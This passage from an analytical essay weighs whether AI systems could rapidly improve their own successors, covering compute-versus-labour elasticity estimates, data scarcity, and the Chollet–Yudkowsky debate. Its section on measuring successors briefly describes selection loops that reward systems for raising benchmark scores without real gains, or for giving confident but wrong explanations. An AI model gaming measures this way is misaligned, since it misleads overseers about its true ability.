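Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and for each they estimated staff numbers, wages, the price of computing and how much computing the company used for research. They then looked at how the ratio of computing to staff changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages.

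When they counted plain computing power, the elasticity was 2.58, which suggests that labour can replace computing quite easily. But models grew enormously over the decade, and an experiment that was informative in 2016 might reveal little about a model from 2024. Whitfill and Wu therefore also counted how many experiments near full size a company could run:

*E* = *x* × (computing for research) / (computing for training).

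Here *x* accounts for what researchers can learn from smaller AI models. If they can extrapolate from experiments a thousandth the size of the full training run, *x* is 1,000. With this measure, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

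Both answers rest on the fact that companies devoted a growing share of their research budgets to computing. A unit of computing was getting cheaper relative to wages, so companies seem to have been replacing labour with it. But the cost of a near-full-size experiment was rising faster than wages, and a company that spends a growing share of its budget on something increasingly expensive probably can't do without it.

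Neither figure deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu took a report of how OpenAI divided its computing in 2024 and assumed that every company had used the same proportions every year. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the number of near-full-size experiments never changed, which could make the figure of −0.10 badly wrong. The figure of 2.58 fell to 0.89, just below 1, when they calculated the price of computing differently.

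The choice between the two measures greatly affects how likely an intelligence explosion looks. If labour can replace computing, an explosion depends on the returns to research, as in the standard growth equation. If it can't, computing caps research effort, and an explosion would require ideas to become so much easier to find that even a fixed team of people would keep speeding up. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

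In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and seven colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the earlier result inconclusive. A company could settle the matter by randomly varying its teams' staff and computing, but this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both. Ho and Whitfill had also argued, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, that the existing data are too weak to settle the debate.

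No one has run such a test yet, but the discussion of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* includes a good thought experiment. In it, a company has all of OpenAI's computers, but its staff think ten times more slowly and the best of them are only as good as OpenAI's median employee. This company would surely make much slower progress. If slower researchers would reduce progress that much, it would be odd if faster ones hardly increased it.

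Davidson thinks this may be the strongest argument against a limit set by near-full-size experiments, though not a conclusive one. Researchers today say they want more computing power, whereas the slow researchers would have more than they could use. Thinking might therefore be the main limit at their speed but not at ours. Still, it would be quite a coincidence if extra thinking stopped being useful at about the amount today's staff can do.

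### Getting more from each experiment

Running smaller experiments can ease a shortage of computing power. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models. If an AI system learned to use experiments a thousandth of full size instead of a hundredth, the same computers could run ten times as many. But this would be a one-time gain. For progress to keep accelerating, the system would have to continually find ways to learn from even smaller experiments.

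Some improvements may also be useful only in large models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme formula,

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

where *C* is capability, *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the computing power for training. If *T* is 10, improving *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Improving it from 10 to 1,000 achieves nothing until the company gets more computers. The finding by Gundlach and colleagues that most past gains depended on model size suggests that reality is at least partly like this. However, researchers may have found methods that suit large models because companies kept building larger ones. With a fixed supply of computers, they would have had more reason to look for something else.

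Choosing experiments better could also help, because current agents waste some of their computing power. In *ComputeWise* (2026), agents took a median of 1.44 times as long to reach a well-supported answer as a comparison schedule did. The study kept only tasks on which the waste persisted, and the schedule used information the agents lacked, so the figure doesn't measure typical waste. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), agents on much faster chips did no better research. Their average score from an automated reviewer fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26, and the study attributes this to poor experimental design.

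*TasteVal* (2026) tests an AI researcher's judgement separately from its coding ability. It limits the researcher's experiments to 40 hours on a single chip and has another agent write the code. For now, then, some AI researchers are limited more by their judgement than by computing power. Better judgement would let them get more out of the same machines, but those gains would eventually end because there would be no wasted computing left to eliminate.

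The remaining option is to make the code more efficient. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that past improvements in algorithms have reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs. If efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many experiments of a given size and twice as many AI researchers, so neither would limit the other.

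Efficiency gains let a company run more experiments only if the experiments can stay the same size. If a useful experiment has to be, say, 1 per cent as large as the full training run, and the company uses its efficiency gains to train a more powerful model, it can't run any more experiments than before. A company that wanted only a modestly better successor could instead make the full run smaller and have more computing power left for research. The limit is therefore less serious for the first superhuman system than for a long series of ever more powerful ones.

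### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues also estimated how close AI is to accelerating its own progress without any more people or computers. Their condition has three factors. The return to research is about 1 in their estimate. The response of capability to better algorithms is about 6.5, measured with an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. The increase in research effort from one more point on the index is unknown. The product of the three has to exceed 1, so the unknown factor has to exceed

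1 / 6.5 ≈ 0.15, or 15 per cent per point.

Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity, and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. The company's researchers reported that AI had made them four times as productive by then. If so, each point raised their productivity by about 9 per cent. At 15 per cent a point, they would have become more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure too high, but conclude that even on that figure, AI progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration.

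However, the 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and they expect the value of each point to be rising. Even if it passes 15 per cent, the acceleration may not last. Suppose half the computing in a training run goes to a process that AI can improve and half to one that it can't. Even if AI eliminates the computing needed for the first half, the run only becomes twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

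More computers would help, but AI can't get them by thinking alone. Chips and data centres take years to produce, and local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Lambert's case for friction

In *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 Interconnects essay, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI is already improving AI but expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential, because friction will use up much of the gain. One small source of delay, in Lambert's view, is that people will still decide which projects get expensive computing, and are unlikely to let AI systems spend billions of dollars on their own experiments.

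A larger limit is that extra agents become less and less useful. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents working on different parts of a problem. Some people can find useful work for 30 or 40, but hardly anyone can think of 300 worthwhile tasks every day. Lambert expects AI systems that manage other agents to have the same trouble soon.

OpenAI used roughly 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, about six months after Lambert predicted that directing that many AI workers at a single problem would be nearly impossible. Unlike those agents, ten thousand agents designing a successor would need a new training run to test each idea, and they would be competing for the same computers.

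### When human examples run out

Language models have learned mostly from data produced by people. Chan and colleagues report that internet data is on course to grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress beyond 2028. Quality is also a problem, because people can't easily write examples of work better than their own.

Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (2026) reports a dispute over how much a lack of data would slow progress. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy organisation GovAI, argues that much of the data an automated researcher needs doesn't exist, because people have never written down much of what they know about designing experiments or running huge computing clusters, and some of the knowledge depends on studies that nobody has done. Reed thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and described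 their work aloud, it would take months to collect enough material, and the first attempt to use it would fail.

Peter McIntyre runs a company that builds practice tasks for AI models, and he already has a similar problem because good tasks need experts, who are in limited supply. Davidson is more optimistic, because people show that much more efficient learning is possible. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, with a tiny fraction of the data that driverless cars have needed.

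In a later essay, Forethought concedes that improving data will be harder above what it calls the human-quality ceiling, which is roughly the quality of the best examples that developers can easily get from human experts and their work. Up to that point, developers can improve data by collecting good examples or filtering out bad ones, but beyond it AI has to produce something better than anything it learned from.

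Forethought's essay suggests two ways to do this. One is reinforcement learning, because a model's successful attempts can be better than anything a person could have produced. The other is to let a model think for a long time about a question, then train its successor to give the improved answer straight away. The successor can repeat the process from a higher starting point.

New methods would also be hard for AI models to learn. Today's models understand the transformer well because they were trained on millions of explanations of it and programs that use it. If an AI researcher invents a replacement, no such material will exist, and a few AI-written papers won't be enough for a model that needs many examples to learn anything. The AI could generate a large and varied set of examples, but this would take time and computing power, a burden Forethought calls a paradigm tax.

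The essay's main claim is that these problems would slow an explosion, but progress would still speed up. For example, if one step would otherwise take four months and the next one month, the lack of human data might stretch them to six months and six weeks, so the second would still be quicker than the first. Forethought would be surprised if data problems made the whole process take more than twice as long.

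This holds only if the lack of data delays every step by about the same proportion. If it made the first step take 50 per cent longer and the second six times as long, both would take six months and progress would not accelerate. The delay could well grow like this if the results became harder to check. Developers have to cross the human-quality ceiling to build the first superhuman successor, so even a one-time delay would weaken the claim that human-level AI could build that system quickly.

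### Where answers are easy to check

Both ways of making better data require telling good answers from bad ones. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often do this, so models can generate problems and keep the solutions that work. AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself. But self-driving cars have taken decades, partly because mistakes on real roads are dangerous and each attempt takes time.

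AI research ranges from speeding up code to choosing a research direction. Thinking for longer may produce a longer argument for a direction but not a better one.

Forethought replies that a learning method can transfer even when a trained model doesn't. AlphaZero's method works for both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess can't play Go. The transformer was first used to process language and now also works for images and sound. An AI researcher might therefore develop an efficient learning method on problems with checkable answers, then use it to learn messier work from as little data as people need.

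This is a good argument that such a method could be widely useful once it existed. But the AI would have to invent the method before benefiting from it, and Epoch AI's test suggests that models are still poor at inventing training methods.

### Measuring a successor

A company developing a successor to its AI system has to know which candidate is best. Benchmarks are quick and cheap to use, but a system can improve its score without becoming more useful. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, gives the example of SWE-bench, a test in which models fix problems in real software projects. The projects' maintainers would reject almost half the fixes that automatic graders accept. Reed's title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

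A simple calculation shows how this can distort a self-improving loop. Suppose a company tests 100 candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. Each score is the candidate's real ability plus an error. If both vary in the familiar bell-shaped way and are unrelated, the share of the winner's apparent advantage that is real will average

*s*² / (*s*² + *e*²),

where *s* is the standard deviation of real ability and *e* is that of the errors. If they are equal, half the advantage is real. If the candidates become more alike and *s* falls to half of *e*, only a fifth is. So a test that was good enough to find large improvements may be nearly useless for finding small ones.

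Another test will expose errors that are due to chance. A consistent flaw in the test is more serious, such as giving high scores to confident explanations even when they are wrong. Successors may inherit the habit of giving such explanations, and further rounds of selection will strengthen it. Suppose each round appears to improve the system by 20 per cent but improves it by only 10. After ten rounds, the system will seem 6.2 times as good as the original but will be only 2.6 times as good. Its makers may then trust it with decisions that require the higher level of ability.

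People therefore need a measure of progress that the loop didn't use to choose the system and that the system can't influence. The hidden measure in AIDE², Weco's self-improving research agent, partly met this standard. An AI judge may not meet it, since *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* reports that automated reviewers rated papers by AI agents more highly than human reviewers did.

Reed argues that in most fields only real-world use can provide a reliable signal. A data centre full of AI researchers can't discover what customers or voters want by simulating them, because some of that information doesn't exist until people respond to the real thing. Forethought answers that a company automating its own research already has access to the real setting for that work. This reply is strong for AI research, but weaker for the other work a generally superhuman system would have to do.

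Even within AI research, the most relevant test is slow. To learn whether a successor is a better designer, the company has to let it design something, which may take another full generation. Smaller tests are quicker, but they can miss skills that matter when many parts have to work together. Lambert estimates that over 90 per cent of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in gaining the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, especially if the model mustn't get worse at anything else. An agent that is excellent at raising one score may be poor at making these last gains without losses elsewhere.

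### Bodies, culture and tools

François Chollet, who created the neural-network software Keras, argued for a broader limit in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He thought intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing, a culture and a supply of tools, so improving only the brain would achieve little. Yudkowsky answered the essay point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

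Chollet began with the "no free lunch" theorem, which proves that no method of solving problems beats random guessing when averaged over every possible problem. Yudkowsky replied that the real world isn't a random selection of possible problems, because it contains patterns. A simple rule for predicting coin flips puts the chance of heads at

(heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2).

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule gives the next flip a 151/227 chance of heads, or about 67 per cent. It starts with no knowledge of the particular coin, yet it soon predicts well for almost any biased one. A human mind can learn many more kinds of pattern, and a machine might learn more still. Yudkowsky is clearly right here, since the theorem would otherwise also count against people being more capable than octopuses.

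Chollet also argued that minds need suitable bodies and surroundings. A human brain in an octopus might never learn to control eight arms, and children who grow up without human culture don't develop normal human abilities. Yudkowsky accepted that a mind needs some experience but saw no reason why it must need decades of it. Human children normally have other people around, so there was no selection pressure for a brain that could manage without them, but an engineer might have reason to design one.

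Chollet also observed that people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world or solve every major problem. Yudkowsky answered that human brains all have nearly the same size and design, so the differences between people are weak evidence of what a very different mind could do, just as the cleverest chimpanzee's failure to build a rocket didn't show that people couldn't reach the Moon.

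Chollet and Yudkowsky's disagreement about the role of civilisation bears more directly on whether an AI could design its successor. Chollet argued that no individual could build human-level AI. He expected millions of people to create it together over a long time, using books, computers and one another's ideas, and he thought a superhuman AI would be equally unable to build a better AI alone. Yudkowsky pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that played itself for three days and surpassed everything people had learned about Go. He also cited a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who chose their moves together. These examples show that a large group doesn't always outperform one better mind, but both come from games with fixed rules.

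Chollet said that researchers' brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky guessed that if those brains ran a thousand times faster, progress might speed up 50-fold. By Amdahl's law, this implies that all but about 2 per cent of the present work would speed up with the researchers. That seems optimistic when full training runs take months, although Yudkowsky assumed that the faster researchers would choose smaller experiments. Even a speed-up much smaller than 50-fold would contradict Chollet's claim.

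Chollet argued that science already improves itself, because discoveries lead to better tools, yet it advances at a roughly constant rate while the effort behind it keeps growing. He said this happens because as one part of a system improves, other parts limit the whole. Yudkowsky broadly accepted this description of recent science but mostly blamed human institutions. He added that the world economy has grown exponentially despite its bottlenecks, because people find ways around them. The steady pace of science is evidence of diminishing returns, but it comes from a period when research effort grew gradually, so it can't show what would happen if effort rose a thousandfold in a year.

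Language models have since weakened the argument about bodies and upbringing, because they learned mathematics and programming without either. They are also far less specialised than the systems Chollet described in 2017. Most of what they know comes from human writing, which supports his view that much of human intelligence is stored in culture. But a machine can absorb that culture much faster than a child can, so this dependence is less of an obstacle than Chollet supposed.

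The Navier–Stokes proof is evidence for both men's views. The agents' success is hard to reconcile with the idea that human brains were never the bottleneck, but it also depended on earlier human work and a great deal of computing power.
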